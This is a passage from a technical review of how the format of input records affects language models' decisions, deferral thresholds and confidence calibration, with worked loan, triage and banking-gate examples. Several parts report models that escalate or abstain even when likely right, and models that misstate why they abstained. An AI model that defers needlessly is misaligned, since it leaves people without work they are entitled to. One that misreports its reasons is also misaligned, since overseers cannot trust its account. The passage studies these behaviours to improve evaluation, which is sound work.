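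Azime and colleagues found that, in loan decisions, some serializations improved a model's performance but widened the disparities between groups of applicants. A bank that chose its format by accuracy alone could therefore end up with a less fair system.

### Studies that find little effect of format

In several other studies, format appears to matter little. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, context mattered more than format. Including both the column names and a description of the task raised the AUROC of four of the five models by 0.10 to 0.14 over a request with neither. Two of the five formats tested hide the column names, so the largest differences between formats partly reflect missing information. When the researchers ranked the formats from 1 to 5 on each dataset, the average ranks of the three that keep the names differed by only about half a place. The best format also varied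 between models, with GPT-4o-mini doing best with Markdown and Qwen3-14B with HTML.

In *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025), Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues had GPT-5 predict from medical measurements whether patients had lupus nephritis, a kidney disease. It was right 77.8% of the time with CSV, JSON and Markdown, and 66.7% of the time with key-value pairs. DeepSeek's model scored 83.3% with JSON and 72.2% with the other three formats. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply a test group of 18 patients, so GPT-5 got two more patients wrong with key-value pairs than with the other formats.

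As with the ten invented loan applications, GPT-5 could have made different decisions in each format despite its identical scores. In each of the three formats, it must have diagnosed three healthy patients as sick and missed one sick patient. If these were different patients each time, its diagnoses in any two formats would differ for eight of the 18 patients.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, used a much larger set of 2,000 questions and claims and also examined the models' internals. Accuracy typically differed by 1 to 2 points between Markdown and HTML, and for most models the difference was within the margin of uncertainty. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.2% with Markdown and 61.4% with HTML.

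A language model processes its input in layers, each passing a revised internal representation to the next. In the early layers, the models spread their attention more widely over HTML tables than over Markdown ones, perhaps because HTML contains so many tags. In the deeper layers, the representations of the two formats became more similar. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early layers process the notation and the later ones extract a meaning that depends less on it, which may be why the models can handle both formats.

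The convergence of the representations plausibly explains the similar averages, but it doesn't show that the two formats lead to the same decisions. The researchers observed the convergence on two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances. Representations that are close can also still differ, and on the margin account, a small difference is enough to flip a borderline case. The representations could therefore converge while a small share of decisions keeps flipping.

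### Averages and single decisions

These studies disagree largely because the three that found little effect compared only average scores, which can barely change even when many individual answers do. In the tests by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic's service answered 55.4% of the medical questions correctly in Markdown and 57.2% in JSON, but its answers differed between the two formats on 16.1% of the questions.

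*The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on questions from ten datasets, with each table in 35 versions that combined seven formats with the original layout or one of four changes to it, such as shuffled rows or swapped rows and columns. For any one model, average scores in different formats differed by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no format was consistently best. On single questions, however, the gap between a model's best and worst score across the 35 versions averaged 0.30 for the steadiest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.51 for the least steady.

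Those gaps exaggerate the effect a bank would see from switching formats, because they compare the best and worst of 35 attempts, including those with shuffled and transposed tables. Some of the datasets also grade free text by its overlap with a reference answer, so rephrasing an answer can change its score even if the meaning stays the same. Still, the contrast with the averages is too large to dismiss.

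When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ranked the 14 models using only one version of each table, the ranking also depended heavily on which version they picked. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Using ten versions instead of one raised W by more than 0.35 on average. Asking 50 questions in two versions gave about as reliable a ranking as asking 100 questions in one. Some reshuffling was to be expected because many of the models had similar scores, but the result is still a reason not to call one model more cautious than another based on a single format.

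Wang and colleagues found that asking models to work step by step raised accuracy in both formats but did not reliably close the gap between them. The difference between Markdown and HTML stayed below one point for Qwen2.5-7B but grew from one point to four for Llama 3.1-8B, because reasoning helped much more with Markdown. These are small models, and the results are again averages. Zhang, Ye and Zha tested GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning switched off, so its flip rates may not hold when it reasons first. Reasoning could settle some borderline cases by working through the figures, but a long chain of randomly sampled words could also raise the re-send rate.

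## How deferral is measured and what changes it

A model that can refer an application has to pick the decision that seems most likely to be right and judge whether that decision is safe enough to act on. The flips that Zhang, Ye and Zha counted concern only the decision, because their models could not refer anything. A format could change whether the model acts on its decision even if the decision stays the same.

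### The cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the deferral threshold from two costs. Say that a loan officer's review costs *R*, a wrong decision costs *E*, and a right decision costs nothing. If the model's decision has probability *p* of being right, acting on it costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average, while referring the application costs *R*. Referral is cheaper when *R* < (1 − *p*)*E*, which rearranges to

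*p* < 1 − *R*/*E*

For the earlier example of an error four times as costly as a review, this gives a confidence threshold of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Suppose the model's confidence that approving an application is correct is 0.78 when the input is JSON and 0.72 when it is written in sentences. If a review costs one unit, the expected cost of approval is 4 × 0.22 = 0.88 units for the JSON version and 4 × 0.28 = 1.12 for the sentence version. The model should therefore approve the JSON version and refer the sentence version for review, although "approve" is its best guess for both.

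A needless referral does little harm for a single application, because the two options cost almost the same near the threshold. If 0.78 is the correct probability, the referral wastes 0.12 of the cost of a review. The added workload depends on how many applications lie near the threshold. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 applications have accurate JSON confidences spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.81, and that writing the applications as sentences lowers each confidence by 0.06. All 300 then go to loan officers. The extra reviews cost 300 units and prevent about 66 errors that would have cost 264, so the bank loses only 36 units, but its staff have 300 more files to read. If only 20 applications were in that range, the staff would have 20 more files to read.

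An application can move in or out of the referral pile without its predicted class changing. In a choice between approving and declining, the predicted class changes when the probability of "approve" crosses 0.5, while the referral decision changes when the confidence crosses 0.75. Three invented applications illustrate the difference.

| Probability of "approve", JSON | Probability of "approve", sentences | Best guess | Treatment, JSON | Treatment, sentences |
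|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | approve both times | approve | approve |
| 0.78 | 0.72 | approve both times | approve | refer |
| 0.52 | 0.46 | changes to decline | refer | refer |

The application whose best guess flips goes to a loan officer in both formats, so the applicant would never notice. On the margin account, with the same random push as before (σ = 0.5), the model's best guess for an application at 78% changes less than 1% of the time, but its confidence drops below the threshold about 37% of the time. Flip rates from models that had to decide therefore can't be converted into rates of changed deferral. The range of confidence in which format can change deferral also depends on the costs of errors and reviews. If an error costs a bank as much as twenty reviews, its threshold is 0.95, and it could see a large format effect where a bank with a threshold of 0.75 sees none.

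### Measuring the threshold a model uses

A model may not follow the cost rule, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight models actually applied. The models predicted whether guests would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve an application, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

Each case took two turns of one conversation. In the first, the model read the case and made a prediction with a one-sentence reason. In the second, it was shown that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Most cases came with a signal, a sentence giving a result from a decision tree (a simple model that sorts cases by their features) fitted to the same data. For a loan, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Because the signal supplied a probability,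 the researchers could vary it and measure how escalation changed without knowing the model's own estimate of its accuracy.

Every model escalated less as the accuracy in the signal rose. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as its implicit threshold.

| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56%; 397B: 81% |
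| GPT-5 | mini: 53%; nano: 91% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92%; 3.3 70B: over 100% |
| Mistral | Small 24B: 85%; Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% at every possible accuracy, so the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were certain to be right. Larger models are not consistently more or less cautious. The larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model has a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5 model. These figures are rough, because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose and one line had to cover all the datasets. They also cover only one input format, because the researchers wrote every case, including the loan applications, as short sentences.

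The subject of a case can matter as well as its difficulty. In a side test with ethical dilemmas about a self-driving car, the six models tested escalated at least 68% of the time, and the signal made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju regard this as reasonable caution about questions with no right answer. But it could complicate format tests, because a model might treat an applicant's case as more serious when it is written as a paragraph than as a row of numbers, and escalate it more often at the same level of confidence.

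### Lower confidence or a higher threshold

To estimate the accuracy the models implicitly assigned themselves, the researchers removed the signal, measured the escalation rate, and found the accuracy that matched this rate on the curve measured with the signal. Suppose a model's escalation rate falls linearly from 80% when the signal gives an accuracy of 60% to 20% when it gives 90%. If the model escalates 40% of cases without the signal, it is behaving as though its accuracy were 80%.

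These self-estimates averaged between 76%, for Llama 3.3 70B, and 97%, for Mixtral 8x7B, while the models' actual accuracies averaged 75% to 80%. The self-estimate was too high in 201 of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. Confidence and caution were largely independent. For example, Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its accuracy but still escalated readily, because its threshold was even higher.

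The method infers a model's belief from its deferrals, so it can misread the effect of a format change. Suppose the model in the example escalates 50% of cases, instead of 40%, when it reads sentences. On the curve measured with JSON, this would indicate that its self-estimate has fallen from 80% to 75%. But its self-estimate might still be 80%, with sentences making it more reluctant to act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem shows why deferrals alone cannot distinguish these explanations. If a bias adds *μ* to every confidence, a model with threshold *τ* defers in exactly the same cases as an unbiased model with threshold *τ* − *μ*. A format that lowers every confidence by 0.06 therefore produces the same deferrals as one that raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.81.

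An evaluator can help distinguish a change in threshold from a change in confidence by measuring the whole curve in each format, with the signal worded identically. If the curve shifts, the model is responding differently to the same stated accuracy, which suggests that its threshold changed. If only the escalation rate without a signal changes, a change in confidence is more likely. This test assumes that the model relies on the signal equally in both formats. If the model also uses its own confidence when it has a signal, a change in that confidence would shift the curve too.

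### Stating the costs

A bank might try to avoid these problems by telling the model what errors and reviews cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence to the prompt saying that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating. They then scored each choice against the 75% threshold, using the signal's accuracy as the probability of a correct answer.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B, correct choices | GPT-5-mini, correct choices |
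|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B made little use of the costs until it could reason at length. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because the model predicted better but escalated less. The researchers then trained it to copy the accuracy from the signal and calculate the expected cost. Nearly all its choices were then correct, even on the film task, which was not in the training data. But without a signal, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four its choices were right only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic but still lacked a good estimate of its own chance of being right, which a change of format might disturb.

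Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether stated thresholds have any effect on smaller open models. The study put short factual questions to 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of their training. The instruction stated a threshold *t* and a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*. Under this rule, a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its chance of being right is above *t* and abstaining when it is below.

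Raising *t* should therefore make the models abstain more. Moon also tested adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

| Model | No line, *t* = 0.5 | No line, *t* = 0.9 | With line, *t* = 0.5 | With line, *t* = 0.9 |
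|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The flat response with the line might only reflect a ceiling, since an average of 93% leaves little room for an increase. It might also be rational if the models' confidence was below 50% on almost every question. But a ceiling can't explain the results for the last three models in the table, which had plenty of room and moved by at most 3.4 points. Low confidence can't explain the results without the line, where average abstention fell as the threshold rose. In that condition, a model abstained at one threshold and answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, which is inconsistent if its confidence stayed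 the same.

Moon then showed each model its own earlier answer and stated the probability that it was correct. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. In versions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the model's own estimate of whether the answer was correct affected its decision about as much as the stated probability did. This is the weakness in the two-curve check described above, since an outside signal does not fully replace such a model's own estimate. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with stated probabilities, but its abstention on its own answers hardly changed when the threshold rose.

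These results may not apply to the strongest models. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more as the threshold rose, and GPT-5-mini made better choices when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated the costs. The safer conclusion is that an evaluator can't assume a model applies the threshold in its instructions, and that a high deferral rate is no evidence that it does.

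An evaluator can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had the models answer every question, asked them how likely each answer was to be right, corrected those estimates using questions with known answers, and withheld every answer that fell below the threshold. This procedure kept 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, while models using the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% of the questions at every threshold. In a format test that used this procedure, any change in deferral would have to come from a change in confidence. The test would not predict what happens when a bank lets the model decide what to refer.

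### Wording and the list of answers

Wording alone changed the abstention rate substantially in Moon's experiment. With the threshold fixed at 0.75 and no "I abstain" line, one paraphrase of the rule led to 35% abstention and another to 10%. A line permitting abstention without mentioning a threshold led to 55%, and a line asking only for a brief reply led to 9%. *I-CALM*, by contrast, found that paraphrasing an instruction barely changed the calibration error of stated confidence. Different models and instructions may explain the discrepancy, but measured deferral could also be more sensitive to wording than calibration error is.

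The effect of adding an option to abstain depends on the type of question. When Ling and colleagues added an "Unknown" option to true/false questions, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. The same option had little effect on questions with four substantive answers, where no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any dataset. Labelling the true/false answers A, B and C changed the results little, so the lettering does not explain the difference. A loan model that chooses between approving and declining also has two substantive answers, so adding "refer" could have a similarly large effect.

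The models chose "Unknown" much more often when that was the correct answer. However, they were poor judges of their own reasons for abstaining. When asked why they had abstained on answerable questions, they attributed 95% to 100% of those abstentions to the question being impossible to answer. An evaluator who finds more referrals on inputs written as sentences should not rely on the model to explain them.

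Deferrals also vary when nothing in the request changes. Ling and colleagues took the answerable questions on which a model had abstained and repeated each one three times. The model abstained all three times on 66% of them and answered at least once on the rest. A format test therefore needs to measure how often deferrals, as well as decisions, change when the same request is re-sent.

The position of the deferral option has a smaller effect. Moving "Unknown" between first, second and third place changed abstention by at most 4.1 points in any of Ling and colleagues' comparisons. Han (2026) found a similar effect in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, using questions about people that the text gives too little information to answer. The model abstained on 92.6% of the questions when "unknown" came first, 95.4% when it came second and 95.2% when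 it came third. Each of the 1,402 questions appeared in all three arrangements, so differences between questions cannot explain the gap.

The share of these questions that the model answered when it should have abstained rose by 2.8 points, from 4.6% to 7.4%, an increase of more than half. With a pass mark of 94% abstention, the model would have passed in two arrangements and failed in the third. Changes unrelated to the prompt can affect abstention just as much. In the same study, one of two compressed versions of a model answered 3.1 points more often than the uncompressed version, although this rests on a single run of each. A comparison of two formats should therefore use the same build of the model for both.

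### Deferrals that the permitted answers hide

Some deferrals are missing from the data because the model has no way to express them. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 60 patient descriptions and asked how urgently each patient needed care. Some prompts required one of four letters, which stood for options ranging from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Others allowed free text.

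In free text, Gemma 3 12B sometimes gave a conditional answer, such as sending the patient to an emergency department if their blood pressure was above a certain level and to a clinic otherwise. Two other language models, used as judges, both classed four of its 60 answers as deferrals of this kind. They agreed on two such answers from Qwen3-8B and none from Gemma 3 4B. When the judges had to convert every reply to a letter, all four of the 12B model's deferrals matched the answer key and were scored as correct. A clinician considered three of the four deferrals appropriate. A loan test with only "approve" and "decline" would similarly turn "approve if the payslip confirms the salary" into an approval.

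The triage researchers also checked whether hidden deferrals explained the accuracy gap between letters and free text. Deferrals did not explain the gap in either Gemma model, because most of the differing answers were one level of urgency apart. In Qwen3-8B, at most two of the differing answers could have been deferrals.

A test that allows deferral but records only whether a model abstained does not distinguish asking for more information from handing the decision to a person. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) let models diagnose a patient, ask for one more piece of information, or pass the case to a clinician. It presented each of 50 synthetic patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their information, making 200 cases. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra did not all choose the same action in 137 of them.

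Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases where nothing was missing. The models were not told how much was missing, so asking was understandable, but Gemini did so in only 6% of these cases and GPT in 2%. A bank handles a request for a missing payslip differently from a referral to a loan officer. The input format could shift a model from one kind of deferral to the other, perhaps by marking an absent value as "unknown" instead of leaving it blank, possibly without changing the total deferral rate.

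Adding the option to ask also changed which cases Qwen decided. When Yang and Wu ran the same 200 cases with only "decide" and "abstain", Qwen made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained on the other 63. With "ask" as a third action, Qwen received one more piece of information each time it asked, as long as any remained. In this version, 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses were no longer correct, 14 of the 32 wrong ones became correct or went to a clinician, and 15 of the 63 abstentions became correct diagnoses. Overall, the share of cases with a correct diagnosis fell by 13.5 percentage points, while the share with a wrong one fell by only one point.

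The effects in the last three parts come from changes to instructions, stated costs, answer options or the permitted form of the reply, so they are indirect evidence about input format. They do show that a model's deferral rate can change by tens of percentage points while the question stays the same. A format test must therefore keep everything outside the record identical.

### What happens when the input itself changes

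The most direct test is Khatchadourian's experiment with the two gates that allow, review or block a banking assistant's actions. One gate was DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, which wrote its verdict as JSON. The other was Jev, one of the typed decision models that Zhang, Ye and Zha also tested. Each gate judged 44 situations three times in each of four versions: the original, one with renamed tool-call identifiers, one with reordered and respaced JSON, and one with both changes. The table compares the flips in excess of the re-send rate.

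| Change to the input | Tasks with complete data | Jev's excess flips minus DeepSeek's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers renamed | 38 | +0.9 points | −7.0 to +9.7 |
| JSON reordered and respaced | 40 | +8.3 points | 0 to +17.5 |
| Both | 40 | +10.0 points | +0.8 to +20.0 |

Khatchadourian published only the difference between the gates, so the size of the effect on either gate is unknown. Excesses of 1 and 9.3 points would give the same 8.3-point difference as excesses of 20 and 28.3. That difference is a net of only ten verdicts in 120. The interval for both changes together lies above zero, but eight missing verdicts ruled out the significance tests Khatchadourian had planned, so this result is suggestive at best.

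These flips may involve few deferrals. In a separate set of constructed situations, the correct verdict was "review" whenever required evidence was missing. DeepSeek returned "review" in 56 of 107 such requests, while Jev returned it in 2 of 108 and otherwise allowed or blocked the action. If Jev behaved the same way in the format test, most of its extra flips would have been between "allow" and "block".

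In the banking system, input format could also affect deferral without any judgement by a model. The system gave a verdict of "review" whenever the input to a gate exceeded 90,000 bytes. This limit held back 259 of the 916 actions proposed to the DeepSeek gate and 222 of the 864 proposed to Jev, more than a quarter at each gate, before the model had read them. In any system with such a limit, a long format such as HTML would produce more deferrals than a short one such as CSV.

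Kim and colleagues' experiment with questions about tables is larger and compares formats that people choose between in practice. The refusal rates given earlier were all below half a percent, partly because the researchers kept a question only if two small language models had both given the expected answer. This removed many of the difficult questions on which a model might have deferred, so the small gaps between formats are little evidence about records near a deferral threshold. Kim and colleagues also found that LaTeX drew substantially more invalid responses than LTEM, their extension of Markdown. An invalid response is not a deferral by the model, but if a bank's software sends unreadable answers to a loan officer, the officer receives the file just as if the model had deferred.

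Fraile Navarro and colleagues also varied the input, writing each case as either a structured clinical description or a patient's conversational account. With free-text answers, Gemma 3 4B gave four conditional deferrals in 60 cases on structured input and none on conversational input, while Qwen3-8B gave none on structured input and two on conversational input. Even the larger difference could easily be chance, since an exact test on four changes in the same direction gives a p-value of 0.125. A patient's account may also leave out or add details, so some of the deferrals could be responses to different information rather than format.

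## How calibration is measured and what changes it

The cost rule compares a model's confidence with a threshold, so it leads to good decisions only when the confidence is accurate. Suppose a review costs one unit, an error costs four, and a model has 90% confidence in its decision on every loan application. When the applications are in JSON, the model is right on 80% of them, so its errors cost an average of 0.8 units per application. When they are in sentences, it is right on 70%, so its errors cost 1.2 units, which is more than a review. At a threshold of 75%, the model refers nothing in either format, although it should refer every application in sentences. The deferral rates are identical, so only a comparison of confidence with accuracy would reveal the problem.

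### Three ways to obtain a confidence

Stated confidence, as in "approve, 85%", is available from any service, but models often use only a few high values. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5% on one set of table questions.

Token probability is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. For an answer of *k* tokens, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* uses the geometric mean, (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)^(1/*k*), so that length alone does not lower an answer's score. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6.

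Agreement is the share of repeated replies that give the most common answer. With five replies the scale is coarse, so a threshold of 75% means referring every application on which fewer than four replies agree. A model that makes the same mistake in all five replies still scores as fully confident.

The input format can affect a model's token probabilities and its stated confidence differently. For example, writing an application as sentences might lower the token probability of "approve" from 0.95 to 0.80 while the model still states "90%". A format test therefore has to use the same measure of confidence throughout, and its result applies only to that measure.

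### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Let *c*ᵢ be the confidence on record *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To calculate the ECE, an evaluator sorts the *n* answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compares each group's accuracy with its mean confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b*. The Brier score uses no groups and averages the squared error of each confidence:

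Brier = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and ties count half:

AUROC = P(*c*_right > *c*_wrong) + ½ P(*c*_right = *c*_wrong)

Low values are better for the ECE and the Brier score. For the AUROC, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score penalizes a constant confidence even when the ECE is perfect. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a method that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 when half of all answers were right. Its ECE was 0.00, but its Brier score was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for a method that had access to each question's difficulty. *LWCal* (2026), a method for recalibrating classifiers of table rows, warns that flattening probabilities can lower the ECE while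 making decisions worse, so it also uses the Brier score.

The ECE also depends on sample size and on how widely the confidence varies. Because it adds up absolute gaps, chance errors in different groups do not cancel. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 80% confidence on each of 100 records will still have an ECE of about 0.03. If its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, chance alone will raise the ECE to about 0.07. A format that only spreads out a model's confidence can therefore seem to harm its calibration.

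The AUROC does not depend on the level of confidence. A model that gives every right answer 2% confidence and every wrong one 1% has a perfect AUROC, but the cost rule would refer every case. Some studies of tables use the name for a different measure. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, the AUROC measures how well a model's scores separate the two classes, such as people who repay and people who default, not how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

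### When accuracy changes and confidence does not

The loan model from the start of this section has the following scores.

| | JSON | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ECE doubles even though the confidence stays the same. Sentences make the model less accurate, but an evaluator who published only the ECE might conclude that they make it overconfident. The Brier score has the same weakness. When confidence is a constant *c* and accuracy is *a*, the score equals (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). The first term rises from 0.01 to 0.04 and the second from 0.16 to 0.21, so more than half of the increase would have occurred even with perfect calibration.

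The ECE can also stay the same when the model's behaviour changes. If accuracy on the sentences were 0.80 and confidence 0.70, the ECE would be 0.10, as it is in JSON, but the model would be underconfident and would refer every application instead of none. Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence shows the direction of the error, so the results for each format should include this difference as well as the ECE.

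A model's accuracy, mean confidence and ECE can all be the same in two formats even though its confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones better in one of them. Suppose a model decides 100 applications in each format and gets 80 right. In the first format it has 80% confidence in every decision. In the second it has 95% confidence in 60 decisions, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% confidence in the other 40, of which 23 are right. Mean confidence is 0.80 and ECE is zero in both formats, but AUROC is 0.50 in the first and 0.78 in the second. If the model refers applications when its confidence is below the 75% threshold, it refers none in the first format and makes 20 errors, for a total loss of 80 units. In the second it refers 40 and makes three errors, for a total loss of 52. An evaluator therefore needs to publish at least accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and AUROC for each format.

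### Level and ranking

If a format changes only the level of a model's confidence, an evaluator can correct for it afterwards, but a change in the confidence ranking is harder to correct. In the next table, an invented model makes the same four decisions in every column.

| Application | Decision | Confidence, JSON | Sentences, lower level | Sentences, different ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
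| B | right | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| C | right | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| D | wrong | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| AUROC | | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

At a threshold of 75%, the model refers only D in JSON, which is ideal. With the lower level it also refers C, but adding 0.12 to each confidence restores the original result. With the different ranking, it refers B, which it had right, and acts on D, which it had wrong. Neither adding a constant nor applying any other rule that turns higher scores into higher confidence fixes this, because D's confidence would stay above B's.

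The usual recalibration methods all follow such a rule. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to answers whose correctness is known, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, such methods cut the ECE of Llama-3.3-70B from 0.315 to below 0.05 and left its AUROC at 0.518. Adding facts such as the table's size and the question's complexity raised the AUROC to 0.619. These facts could change the ranking because they provided information that the confidence scores lacked.

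### The same answers with different confidence

In an ordinary comparison of two prompts, the model's answers, accuracy and confidence may all change. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* isolates the change in confidence. It tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short questions, giving 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model gave an answer and a stated probability in a single reply. The researchers then held the answer, the stated probability and the judgement of whether the answer was right constant, and measured the token probability of that answer after different texts. These included the bare question and the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and a probability.

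Because the answers and their correctness are fixed, accuracy cannot change. Any difference in a token score's ECE or AUROC must therefore come from the confidence, not from a change in accuracy like the one that doubled the ECE in the loan example.

The researchers compared stated confidence with token probability on ECE and AUROC. After the bare question, the two signals differed in ECE by 0.304 on average. Moving to the original prompt shifted this gap by 0.287, almost as much as the gap itself. The gap in AUROC averaged 0.145 and shifted by 0.189. The 95% interval for the shift excluded zero in 19 of the 20 settings for ECE and in 17 for AUROC. Under each metric, the prompt change reversed which signal scored better in eight settings, counting only reversals that the intervals supported. Two research groups using different prompts could therefore study the same answers from the same model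 and recommend opposite methods.

The averages for the token probability show what happened.

| Token probability of the same answers | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| ECE | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| Settings in which the mean is above accuracy | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The average ECE was practically identical, although mean confidence was almost five times as high, because underconfidence turned into overconfidence of about the same size. The ECE did change in individual settings, and the direction depended on accuracy. The original prompt gave better calibration in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50% and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%.

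The AUROC rose in all 20 settings, so the prompt changed how the answers ranked by confidence as well as the overall level of confidence. Recalibration confirmed this, because the Brier scores still differed after the researchers fitted a separate isotonic curve for each text (0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the original prompt). Applying the curve from one text to the other raised the Brier score in every setting, by 0.124 or 0.149 on average depending on the direction. If input formats have similar effects, a bank that corrects its model's confidence on JSON can't reuse the correction for sentences.

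Most of the change came from the instruction. Adding a request for a short guess raised the average AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, with everything after the instruction held constant. This is plausibly because a model given only the question may be about to write a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable whether or not it is right. Also asking for a probability hardly affected the AUROC but raised the mean token probability from 0.663 to 0.732, so part of a prompt can change how high the probabilities are without much changing how well they rank right answers above wrong ones.

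The shift also appeared in four larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. It was mostly smaller when the models chose from lettered options, a task closer to a loan decision. On that task, changing the prompt shifted the ECE gap by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B on the two question sets. These results are indirect evidence about input format, because the researchers varied the text around the question and not the form of a record.

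### Using the design on table rows

The same method would work for serialized records. An evaluator would collect the model's decisions on applications in JSON, then measure the token probability of each decision after both the JSON and sentence versions of the application. The instruction and the permitted answers would stay the same.

Collecting decisions in only one format would bias the result, because a model tends to give an answer a higher probability in the setting where it chose that answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* compared a model's answers from two prompts. Their token probabilities differed by only 0.008 when both were scored after the bare question, but when they were scored after one of the original prompts, the answer from that prompt scored 0.187 higher.

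A borderline application shows how this could mislead. Suppose the options are "approve" and "decline", and the probability of "approve" is 0.60 in JSON and 0.45 in sentences. The JSON decision is to approve, and confidence in it falls from 0.60 to 0.45 when the evaluator switches to sentences. The sentence decision is to decline, and confidence in it falls from 0.55 to 0.40 when the evaluator switches to JSON. Switching formats therefore seems to lower confidence in both directions. The evaluator should run the test both ways and average the sentence-minus-JSON differences, which cancel out in this case. Keeping only the applications with the same decision in both formats would also avoid the bias, but it would discard many of the borderline cases that matter most for deferral.

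Many commercial services do not return token probabilities. If the service allows it, the evaluator can instead insert the decision into the reply and let the model write only its confidence. In the same study, inserting a model's own answer changed its average stated confidence by at most 0.022 in any setting. The inserted text has to be identical in both formats, because models stated 0.114 more confidence on average in the standard form of a correct answer than in an alternative correct form.

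This design explains a difference in calibration but can't replace an ordinary test. A bank's model will make its own decisions in whatever format it receives, so the bank needs to know how accurate and confident the model is in that format.

### Why some tests find confidence stable

Xia and colleagues found much less variation. They applied ten confidence methods to 11 models and asked each question with ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the confidence across the wordings that led to equivalent answers. Their robustness score is one minus the average of these deviations. On two of their four sets of questions, the average scores for the ten methods ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

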